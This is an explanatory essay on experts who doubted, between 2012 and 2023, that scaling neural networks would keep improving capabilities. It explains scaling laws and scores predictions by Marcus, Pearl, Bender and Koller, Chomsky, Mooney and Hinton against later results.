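# Expert skepticism that scaling neural networks would keep improving capabilities, 2012 to 2023

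## What scaling means and how a prediction is scored

In artificial intelligence, scaling means making a neural network larger and training it on more data with more computation, while keeping the method much the same. A famous 2012 network had 60 million adjustable numbers; by 2022 the largest language models had more than 500 billion. Throughout this growth and into 2023, experts predicted that scaling would stop improving capabilities, that it would never reach some stated goal, or that a different design would have to come first. Some of these experts built neural networks themselves. Others came from linguistics, cognitive science or symbolic AI, the older tradition of programming knowledge as explicit rules. One of them, the psychologist Gary Marcus, published an early skeptical essay in November 2012.

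Whether the skeptics were right depends largely on what they meant. "Neural networks will hit a wall" can be a forecast about a scaling curve, a particular task or human-level intelligence, and evidence that settles one forecast may not bear on the others.

### Networks, training and language models

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many smaller ones, called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes on a result. Training adjusts the network's parameters, most of which are these weights. The parameters start at random values, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains. A program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and works out whether a small increase in each parameter would have made the output better or worse. It then adjusts all the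 parameters slightly and repeats the process with the next example, sometimes trillions of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, give the example of "the cat jumped on the", which greatly narrows down the next word. The model receives a penalty when it gives the actual next token a low probability. Its loss is the average penalty on text it was not trained on, so a lower loss is better. Training the model to predict the next token is called pretraining, and it is the first and usually largest stage of training. Post-training then adjusts the model using examples,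 human ratings or rewards for correct answers.

People use a trained model by giving it a prompt, a piece of text to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, drew attention because it could often do a new task after being given a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. A model can also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. This uses inference compute, the computation a trained model performs while answering. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

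It is less obvious why predicting text should teach a model anything beyond text. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) argued that a model first learns letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words tend to occur together. Each of these lowers the loss a lot, and what remains to be learned is rarer and harder. Choosing correctly between "he" and "she" for someone called Janelle improves the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any human reader would notice the mistake. Branwen concluded that the last small reductions in loss require reasoning. He admitted having found the argument too much like a magic trick, and listed ways it could fail in practice, each of which skeptics predicted: the world might not hold enough text, a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, or abstraction might need an entirely different architecture.

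### The ImageNet result of 2012

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest in which programs learned from about 1.2 million of the photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture, and its error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. The winners had error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

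In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered the neural network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet contest. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The team got that result by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on extra images. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's data gave an error of 16.4%, and a single network gave 18.2%. Training one network took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards.

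Hardly anyone in computer vision had been working this way. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) counts no deep learning entries in the first two contests and one in the third. In a prologue added years later, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, who developed this type of network, because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. According to Understanding AI, a mentor warned Fei-Fei Li, who led the building of ImageNet, that she had taken the idea much too far, and few colleagues thought that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many pictures. Opinion then changed quickly. The contest's history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), records that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used networks of AlexNet's type,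 as did almost all teams in 2014.

Scale probably accounts for most of this improvement. According to Understanding AI, a LeCun network of 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and a thousand times the parameters, with few other differences in architecture. But the Toronto team also credited a simpler type of neuron that trained several times faster, and dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers during training so that the network memorizes less. How surprising the jump was is also open to some argument. AI Impacts, in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, found that it did not amount to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. At 2.4 percentage points a year, it comes to about four years, though that rate is based on only two contests, too few to establish a reliable trend.

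The 2012 paper predicted that its results "can be improved simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics chips] and bigger datasets". The winning error rate did fall, to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's error rate at about 5%. But the later winners had changed the design as well as the size, and Krizhevsky and colleagues credited part of the gains to technical advances. People who accept all these figures can therefore still disagree about whether the improvement counts as scaling.

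### Scaling laws

For language models the relation between size and error became precise enough to write down. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when data and training time were not the bottleneck, the loss followed

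L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076, with N₀ ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³,

where L is the loss and N the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters the formula gives a loss of 2.30, and for one ten times larger, 1.93. Put as probabilities, the typical chance that the model assigns to the actual next token rises from 10% to about 14%. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

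Believers in scaling can point out that each doubling brings the same percentage improvement, and doubters that each doubling requires a larger increase than all the growth before it. The trend also can't continue forever, because text is never fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to break down at or before about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, because by then the loss they predicted from compute would be lower than so little data could support. A scaling law describes only the range over which it was measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, calls it a local empirical model and warns against reading it as a universal theorem.

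Part of the 2020 result was soon out of date. It implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, so about 3.2 times each. They traced much of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is and normally shrinks over the course of training. The earlier team had used one schedule for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Their fitted formula has separate terms for parameters and data, and a floor:

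L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens and E stands for the unpredictability of text itself.

To test the new rule, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found errors in one of the three methods behind the rule. Once corrected, it agreed with the other two. A skeptic in 2021 would therefore have been right that adding parameters alone was wasteful, but wrong to conclude from this that language models were near their limit.

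A model's loss does not show which tasks it can do. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would bring better results on tasks that people care about, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin center their criticism on this gap. A flat loss curve would refute the prediction that loss will keep falling with compute, but nothing can refute the prediction that new abilities will emerge unless someone specifies which abilities and at what model size. Branwen asked doubters to be equally specific about which task and what number would change their minds. Both demands seem fair, and few people on either side had met them.

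### Three claims that sound alike

Skeptical predictions about scaling come in three kinds. A plateau claim is that larger models will stop improving, in general or on a named task. An insufficiency claim is that scaling helps but cannot by itself reach a stated goal, such as human-level intelligence. A new-design claim is that a named ability needs a different architecture or learning method. Here is an invented sentence of each kind, all about multiplication:

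- Plateau: "A model ten times larger will multiply no better than this one."
- Insufficiency: "Larger models will multiply better, but size alone will never give them human-level intelligence."
- New design: "No network that only learns to predict text will multiply long numbers reliably; someone will have to build in the rules of arithmetic."

Suppose a model's score on long multiplication rises from 20% to 60% when it is made ten times larger without changing its design. This refutes the plateau claim. It doesn't refute the insufficiency claim, under which such a gain is expected, or the new-design claim, because 60% is not reliable. If a still larger model of the same kind then reaches 99.9%, that refutes the new-design claim too, but not the insufficiency claim. The insufficiency claim may be right, or it may be one that no multiplication test could count for or against.

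The third sentence is an argument about systematic generalization, the ability to apply a known rule to new combinations of familiar parts. Its author wants a hybrid (or neurosymbolic) system, which joins a neural network to explicit symbols, rules or programs.

Suppose the model reaches 99.9% by writing a short program and running it. Whether this counts as a result of scaling depends on how the word is defined. Strictly, scaling means only more pretraining of the same kind, with a larger network, more text and more compute. Loosely, it covers anything done with large neural networks, including post-training with rewards, long chains of thought, extra inference compute and the use of outside tools. Even believers differed on this in 2020. Branwen's essay contrasted OpenAI's bet that a simple architecture mostly needed to grow with what it described as DeepMind's view that researchers still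 had to find the right algorithms piece by piece.

By 2026 the systems in use were clearly of the loose kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such a system as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls outside tools and keeps track of the task. A skeptic can call this the hybrid system that critics had asked for, while a believer in scaling can answer that nearly all of its capability comes from the large network. How much each part contributed has to be measured, but the same prediction against scaling can be right on the strict reading and wrong on the loose one, so a prediction whose wording fits both should fairly get a verdict on each.

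### Scoring a prediction

Scoring a prediction fairly requires its exact wording, its date, any deadline, a test that its author would have accepted at the time, and the outcome by December 2026. A high benchmark score does not refute a claim about understanding if the author never offered that benchmark as a measure of it. An author who did name a test cannot replace it with a harder one after a model passes. A prediction of "not within ten years" is correct if the result arrives in year eleven.

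There are four verdicts.

- Failed: the result that the skeptic ruled out came about, within the deadline if there was one, and without the change that the skeptic had said it would need.
- Right about the route: the result came, but through a change the skeptic had called for.
- Held: the result had not come by the deadline, or by December 2026 where there was none. For a "never", this can only mean that it has held so far.
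- Cannot be scored: the wording, the date or the test is too vague to tell, or the evidence does not decide it.

The last verdict, that a prediction cannot be scored, can apply even to a belief that proved mistaken. The doubts about neural networks before AlexNet are an example. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that most vision researchers had assumed that a network learning only from labeled examples would never solve object recognition. That assumption was mistaken, since by 2015 a network had a lower error rate on the ImageNet task than a trained person. It still cannot be scored as a prediction, because the wording comes from the researchers whose network had succeeded, writing in hindsight, and includes no named skeptic, date or agreed test.

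Some forecasters have scored their own predictions. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen predicted, among other things, that for the next two years the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. A later note in the same text marks this as the most important wrong prediction and cites the launch of ChatGPT as the reason. Few of the skeptics' predictions have a two-year horizon or were scored by the people who made them. People also usually remember a forecast because it turned out strikingly wrong or strikingly right, so counting verdicts on the predictions still quoted cannot show how often skeptics in general were mistaken.

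## Arguments from language, symbols and causation

Some skeptics argued, without relying on any curve or benchmark, that a system that learns statistical patterns lacks something a particular ability requires, and that no amount of scaling could supply it. A single network with that ability would refute such an argument, as long as people could agree that the network had it.

Most arguments from principle combine a claim about performance with a claim about understanding, and the two should be judged separately. Anyone with access to a network can test the claim that no network will answer a given question correctly. The claim that no network will understand the question is harder to check, because someone who believes it can accept every correct answer and still deny that the network understands.

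### Variables and rules

Many of these arguments go back to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 paper about the human mind by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and called this property systematicity. Someone who had memorized a phrase book would not have it, since a person can learn one page without learning the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by arguing that thoughts, like sentences, consist of reusable parts, so anyone who has the parts and the rule for combining them can have both thoughts. The neural networks of the 1980s had units and weights but no structured expressions, so nothing in their design ensured that a network that could understand one sentence could also understand the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn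 concluded that the mind, at the level psychologists describe, is not a network of this kind.

The argument is narrower than it may seem, because they allowed that a network could implement a system of symbols. According to *Systematicity redux*, networks either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing a language of thought, in which case they offer no alternative to one. A network that handles both sentences about John therefore does not refute the argument.

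One of Fodor and Pylyshyn's supporting arguments, which does bear on language models, was that networks could not have expandable memory. Adding tape to a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, gives it more memory without changing its program, but adding units to a network changes the network itself. However, a language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back has a kind of tape, limited by the longest text it can take in.

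Gary Marcus turned this tradition into a forecast about deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. In *The New Yorker* in November 2012, he called it "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He wrote that such networks had no way to represent causal relationships and no obvious way to perform logical inferences, and that they would probably have trouble with abstract ideas such as "sibling" or "identical to". The essay's best-known line, which Marcus repeated on a slide in *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place* in 2023, compares deep learning to a better ladder, which doesn't necessarily get anyone to the moon. Marcus hedged his argument carefully, claiming that deep learning was insufficient without ruling out large gains from it.

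Marcus (2018) gave a fuller version of the argument that January in *Deep Learning*, distinguishing interpolation, or filling in between known examples, from extrapolation, or going beyond them. His favorite illustration was his own 1997 experiment, in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output and showed them only even numbers. The networks then copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, answering 14 when given 15, for example.

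In binary, even numbers end in 0, so the output unit for the last digit had to stay off throughout training, and the network learned to keep it off. It therefore turned 15, which is 1111, into 1110, or 14. A person given the same examples sees a rule with a variable in it (the output equals the input) and applies it to any number. Adding units and layers to the network did not help. Marcus believed that the networks of 2018 had the same weakness on a larger scale. He cited work by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who lowered the average accuracy of sixteen models from 75% to 36% by inserting distracting sentences into reading-comprehension passages.

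#### The schmister example

A schmister, in Marcus's invented example, is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Written as a rule:

x is a schmister of y if x is y's sister and 10 < age of x < 21.

A reader can tell from this one sentence that someone with a 15-year-old sister has a schmister, and that someone whose only sibling is a 15-year-old brother or a 30-year-old sister does not. The reader can also infer that their parents probably have no schmisters, by combining the definition with the unstated fact that most adults' sisters are also adults. Marcus wrote that deep learning lacked any mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, and that it worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. The first claim was plainly true of image classifiers, which could not take a verbal definition as input.

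A language model can take in a definition through its prompt, which becomes part of the text from which the model computes every later token. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) ran nearly this test in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They gave the model invented words with definitions and asked for a sentence using each. GPT-3 sensibly used "farduddle", for example, which was defined as jumping up and down really fast. Using a new word in a sentence is easier than working out who has a schmister, but the models of 2026 do that as well.

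So the claim about definitions failed, but the complaint about data still holds. A model can use the word "schmister" correctly only while the definition remains in its prompt. To get a model that can use definitions at all, developers train it on far more text than any person could read.

#### Scoring the ten concerns

The 2018 paper lists ten concerns, and the table treats each as a forecast that larger networks without built-in symbols would not remove the problem. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far" and, read literally, describe only 2018. The table reads them as forecasts because Marcus also wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and that reaching human-level flexibility would take entirely different sorts of tools alongside it. The transformer, the 2017 network design behind GPT-3 and its successors, counts as a network without built-in symbols because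 it has no explicit variables or rules.

| Concern in 2018 | Language models by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Needs too much data; cannot learn from a definition | Learn a word from one definition; still need trillions of tokens of pretraining | Failed on definitions, held on data |
| 2. Shallow, with little transfer | One model does a very wide range of tasks, many without task-specific training | Failed |
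| 3. No natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Handle nested clauses and nested program code | Failed on performance |
| 4. Struggles with open-ended inference | Answer questions that depend on unstated background knowledge | Failed |
| 5. Not transparent | Researchers can explain only parts of what a network computes | Held |
| 6. Poorly integrated with prior knowledge | Draw on physics and common sense from text, and on whatever the user adds | Failed on performance |
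| 7. Cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Explain standard examples correctly | Failed on performance; "inherently" cannot be scored |
| 8. Presumes a stable world | Knowledge from training goes out of date; search tools supply newer facts | Cannot be scored: no agreed test |
| 9. Answers cannot be fully trusted | Still make confident mistakes | Held |
| 10. Hard to engineer with | Engineers build products on them, without guarantees for new conditions | Held on guarantees |

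The concerns that failed are about what a model can do, while those that held up are mostly about whether people can rely on it or explain it.

Marcus gave examples for concerns 4 and 6, which makes them the fairest to score. He asked whether the hole is in the carrot or the pin when someone sticks a pin into a carrot, and whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. As far as he could tell, deep learning had little to offer on such problems, and nobody had tried applying it to them. He also asked how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and wrote, "No training set will tell us that." Models trained on a large part of the web were later able to answer that question.

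Marcus had considered a similar approach. Yann LeCun and others were proposing to train networks to predict the next frame of a video, which would require no human labeling. Marcus called such methods useful but expected the same problems to remain, and he saw no progress toward open-ended inference. OpenAI's first GPT model, which applied the same idea to text by predicting the next token, appeared five months later.

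The paper's main conclusion was that deep learning needs other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems. Marcus wanted hybrid systems, and repeated the case in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, December 2018). If scaling means pretraining alone, his conclusion has held so far, since nobody has reached artificial general intelligence that way. Under a looser definition, it can't be judged until people agree on whether a network that writes and runs programs is already the hybrid he asked for.

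In December 2020, half a year after GPT-3, Tsimenidis (2020) restated the case without the earlier hedges in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, calling the networks' failure to extrapolate "absolute". He wrote that if anyone ever automated causal reasoning, it would not be with neural networks, and that a network could not recognize the similarity between "John is father to Mary" and "George is father to John". These claims about performance proved wrong. One of his premises, that networks give every word in a sentence equal weight, was already out of date, because a transformer computes how much weight to give each word in light of the others.

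### Curve fitting and the ladder of causation

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to create the modern mathematics of cause and effect, also published his case in January 2018, and it has the advantage of resting on a theorem. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorted questions into three levels, which he elsewhere called the ladder of causation.

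- Association, written P(y | x): how likely is y, given that we see x?
- Intervention, written P(y | do(x)): how likely is y if we make x happen?
- Counterfactuals, written P(yₓ | x′, y′): given that x′ and y′ in fact happened, how likely would y have been under x instead? An example is what Joe would earn had he finished college, given what he earns without having done so.

Questions at one level require information from that level or a higher one. A small invented example shows why. Suppose half of all patients have a mild form of a disease and half a severe form, and that doctors give a drug to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones. Among mild cases, 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. Among severe cases, 50% recover with it and 40% without. Someone who only looks at the totals sees that 58% of treated patients recover and 72% of untreated ones, so the drug looks harmful.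 If severity influences both who gets the drug and who recovers, the right calculation averages over the two groups:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z),

where z is severity. This gives 70% with the drug and 60% without, so the drug helps.

But the formula depends on an assumption about what causes what. If the drug made cases severe, the first comparison would be the right one and the drug would do harm. The figures are the same under either assumption, so collecting more of them would never show which is true. That requires evidence from outside the data, such as an experiment.

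Pearl's second premise was that machine learning only fits functions to observed data. He therefore placed deep learning, however impressive, on the lowest level and argued that it could not reach the second "regardless of how big the data". He wrote that no learning machine in operation could answer a question about an intervention it had not encountered before, such as "What if we ban cigarettes?" He concluded that a machine with human-level intelligence would need a causal model to guide it, which is a precise new-design claim.

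Five years later Pearl tested it himself, with a puzzle from his own book. A captain signals two soldiers to fire at a prisoner, either shot would kill him, and he dies. The third-level question is whether he would be alive if the first soldier had held his fire. ChatGPT first remarked that shooting people is dangerous, but after more prompting it answered that the prisoner would still have died because the second soldier would have fired, and it called this overdetermination. Pearl gave the answer an A+. He told his co-author Dana Mackenzie that he had had to reconsider his proof (Mackenzie 2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*). He said the ladder's restrictions no longer applied because training text can itself contain causal information from levels two and three, a possibility he had left out of the proof.

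The theorem still holds, but the second premise failed. A medical record is an observation, whereas a sentence such as "smoking causes cancer" reports what people concluded from many observations, experiments and arguments. A network that learns from such sentences gets its higher-level information secondhand, as a student does. Wu and Yu similarly concluded in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that models such as GPT-4 refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, but that his theory of causal models remained valuable as a tool that machines might use. The 2018 claim therefore failed as a prediction about performance, as its author was among the first to acknowledge.

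He kept part of it. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need prompting from scratch if someone gave it a problem of the same structure about inoculations. "It won't generalize," he said. Researchers can test whether a network generalizes by giving it a causal system that no text describes, but its answers alone cannot establish whether it contains a causal model, since that depends on its internal workings.

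A suitable test from psychology is the blicket detector, a device that switches on when someone puts the right objects on it. In some versions any one of the right objects is enough, and in others two are needed together. The player chooses which combinations to try and infers the rule from the results. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) reports that some of the best language models came close to human accuracy at inferring the rule, though they often chose their experiments less efficiently than people did. Like people, they found the rules that need two objects together harder. The blicket detector certainly appears in training text, but the answer to a particular game does not, so copying causal statements can't explain the result. This counts against Pearl's fallback position as far as generalization goes.

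Some of his other doubts in 2023 look weaker. He placed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, at "level one and three-fourths". He argued that a chess program learns that one move works better than another but cannot infer anything about a third move it has not tried. But chess networks such as AlphaZero's had been evaluating unfamiliar positions well since 2017.

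Other causality researchers had changed their minds too. A guest on Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast, which featured the causality researchers Emre Kiciman and Amit Sharma, described being moved by proofs that transformers can represent any computation a Turing machine can perform. Although these proofs don't show that a model has learned causal reasoning, they show that its design does not rule it out, as an argument that such models can't reason causally in principle would require. In January 2026, Pearl still held that language models would not lead to general intelligence, and he gave his reasons to the podcaster Sam Harris (Harris, 2026, *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*). His claim that language models are not enough for general intelligence is much weaker than the one he made in 2018.

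### Meaning and experience

In July 2020 the computational linguists Bender and Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". No benchmark result could refute this argument. The paper won an award at the field's main conference, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate that followed.

*Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text, and meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and the intent that someone uses it to communicate. It argues from these definitions that a language model can't learn meaning, because the training text contains the forms but not the intents.

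Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. But when A designs a coconut catapult and asks how B's copy turned out, the octopus can only send vague praise, because it has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help, and the octopus can't offer any useful advice.

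The last step is a prediction about performance, and Bender and Koller tested it by giving a plea of this kind to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The continuations were fluent but would not have helped someone facing a bear. GPT-3 appeared a few weeks before the conference, and when Gwern Branwen gave it the same plea later that year, some of its replies were usable advice. Language models today routinely give sound advice about bears. The octopus had heard only two islanders chatting, whereas language models are trained on what rangers, hikers and survivors wrote about bears. The reply that persuaded Pearl applies here too: text written by people with experience of the world contains a great deal of information about it.

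Bender and Koller can answer that the octopus would then send A good advice while still not knowing what a bear is. That is correct under their definition, and no output could show otherwise. Their prediction about the bear failed, but their main thesis cannot be tested against what models produce. The thesis also covers fewer and fewer systems, because it concerns models trained only on strings, and nearly every model in wide use has now also learned from human ratings or images. Whether such models reason or understand remains in dispute. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science far from settled.

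In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) made a related argument that is easier to test. They described five "world scopes" from which a system could learn: a small collection of text, the whole written internet, sights and sounds, physical action, and social life. Most research was at the second. They thought that text was reaching diminishing returns and that systems would need other kinds of experience, starting with perception, to learn the rest of meaning.

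Bisk and colleagues based their case for diminishing returns on LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to guess the last word of a passage. Models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters scored within a few points of each other, all below 68%. GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 8 points higher but still missed about a quarter of the words. Bisk and colleagues concluded that the gains from scale were shrinking quickly. Their own figures don't support this, because an elevenfold increase in size added a few points and the next tenfold increase added 8. Brown and colleagues also reported that GPT-3 reached 86.4% when the prompt contained worked examples, so accuracy had not plateaued.

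They also listed questions, one of which asked what "it" refers to when a driver picks a compact parking space because "it" looked big enough, or small enough. "It" is the space in the first version and the car in the second. Models trained only on text still had trouble with this, though larger ones soon handled such sentences. Another question was whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana, which they thought only a system that had handled such things could fully appreciate. A third asked whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make the better frisbee, and they expected even a system trained on endless video to fail it, since it would never have thrown anything. They gave no answer, and there is a case for either plate, since paper is safer to catch and ceramic is heavy enough to fly steadily. A model trained only on text can lay out these considerations, though nobody can score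 its reply without an answer key.

The skeptics were partly right that models would need perception. Answering "Will this car fit through that tunnel?" requires looking at the car and the tunnel, and developers did go on to train their main models on images. This took no new theory of meaning, because a transformer can process small patches of a picture much as it processes tokens of text, so developers could use the same sort of network for both.

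### Explanation and impossible languages

Noam Chomsky, the most prominent linguist of his time, published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in *The New York Times* on March 8, 2023, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4. He wrote it with the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. They argued that programs like ChatGPT have defects that nobody can remove, because they work by statistics, while a human mind seeks explanations and has an inborn universal grammar that limits which languages it can learn.

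Their first example was a falling apple. A program might describe or predict the fall, but thinking, they wrote, means explaining it by saying that the apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity. This is a counterfactual, the top level of Pearl's ladder, and their claim about performance failed in the same way as Pearl's. Any current model will give the explanation and say what would happen without gravity. Someone can object that the model only repeats what physicists wrote, but so do most people who explain why apples fall, and the quality of the model's answer would not settle what the objector means by thinking.

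The second example was "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They suggested that a program might well take it to mean that John refuses to talk to people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. Current models interpret the sentence correctly and can explain its grammar. This alone is weak evidence, because the essay and the many replies to it are now part of the text that models learn from. But models also correctly interpret new sentences with the same structure, so their way of learning does not make the suggested mistake inevitable.

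A third claim concerns languages that no human community could speak, such as one that places a grammatical ending a fixed number of words after the verb. Human languages don't count words in this way. Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that programs such as ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages with equal ease, which would mean that their success reveals nothing about human language. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training small GPT-2-type networks on ordinary English and on versions altered by rules of this kind, some mild and some as drastic as shuffling the words. The networks learned ordinary English best, so "equal ease" was wrong for the cases tested, though the difference was small for the subtler rules. The networks did make progress on languages that Chomsky believes a child could never acquire, so his view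 that they learn differently from children is still open.

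## Doubts from neural-network researchers about their own methods

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. Between 2017 and 2023 each of them said publicly that the methods then in use would not be enough. Unlike Marcus or Chomsky, they saw nothing wrong with learning everything from data. They expected a different kind of neural network, or a different way of training one, to replace those methods. Most of their predictions are therefore new-design claims about a particular component. One way to score them is to check whether that component is still in use.

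### One vector for a whole sentence

An earlier objection came from Raymond Mooney of the University of Texas, who was closer to an outsider. He specialized in semantic parsing, which turns sentences into logical formulas. On June 26, 2014, he opened a workshop on the subject with a talk that ACL's *Workshop Program* (2014) lists as *Semantic Parsing: Past, Present, and Future*. In it he said (the symbols are his), "You can't cram the meaning of a whole %&!$# sentence into a single $&!#* vector!"

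In translation systems of that year, one network read a sentence word by word while updating a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a second network then wrote the translation from that vector alone. The vector had the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

Two replies appeared that September. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's makers, and two colleagues at Google showed that a large network with a single vector could translate English into French slightly better than a standard system of the older kind. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio instead removed the bottleneck, with a method called attention. Their network keeps a separate vector hᵢ for every word of the input. Before it writes each new word, it scores all the input words for relevance, converts the scores into weights aᵢ that add up to 1, and reads the weighted average

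c = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ.

When the model writes the French word for "cat", it puts most of the weight on "cat". It recomputes the weights for every output word, so no single vector has to represent the whole sentence. Its translations stayed good on long sentences, where the single-vector version got worse. The transformer of 2017 was built almost entirely out of attention.

Mooney was right about the approach, since the field solved the problem he raised by changing the design. But his claim that a single vector can't hold the meaning of a sentence was, taken literally, wrong for short sentences. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word, each from a single vector.

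### Backpropagation and capsules

Hinton had doubts about backpropagation, the usual way of working out how to adjust each parameter when training a neural network. The method starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, covering all the parameters in one pass. Hinton had co-written the 1986 paper that made it popular, but in September 2017 he told the news site Axios that he was now "deeply suspicious" of it. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he said, as quoted in *What Neural Nets Really Are*. According to Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017), he thought that material progress would probably require entirely new methods, while other scientists at the same conference still saw a core role for backpropagation.

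Hinton's reasons were that he didn't think the brain worked this way and that people clearly learn without so many labeled examples. Developers did largely remove the need for labels by pretraining on raw text, but they did it with backpropagation, which also trained GPT-3, GPT-4 and the models that followed. The prediction failed, even allowing for the "probably". Hinton more or less reversed it in 2023, when he suggested that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's, because language models store far more facts in far fewer connections.

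His other warning that autumn, in a paper with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst, was about convolutional networks, the kind of network AlexNet was. Marcus quoted the paper as saying that such networks may face "exponential inefficiencies that may lead to their demise", but the three researchers wrote only that it makes sense to ask whether such inefficiencies exist.

A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector at every position in a picture, so a network that has learned to recognize a cat's ear at the top left also recognizes one at the bottom right. It doesn't automatically recognize an ear that is tilted, stretched or larger. One remedy is to copy the detector for every combination of settings, but the number of copies multiplies with each dimension. With ten settings per dimension, position alone takes 10² = 100 copies. Adding size and rotation raises this to 10⁴, and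 covering all six dimensions of a two-dimensional affine distortion takes a million. The other remedy is to collect labeled pictures of every combination, but the number of pictures grows in the same way.

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton proposed capsules, small groups of neurons whose joint output describes whether a part is present and how it is placed. A nose and a mouth count as evidence for a face if they imply the same position and tilt for the face. Hinton expected capsules to matter as much as his earlier work. He told *The New York Times* that he thought "history is going to repeat itself," according to the University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017).

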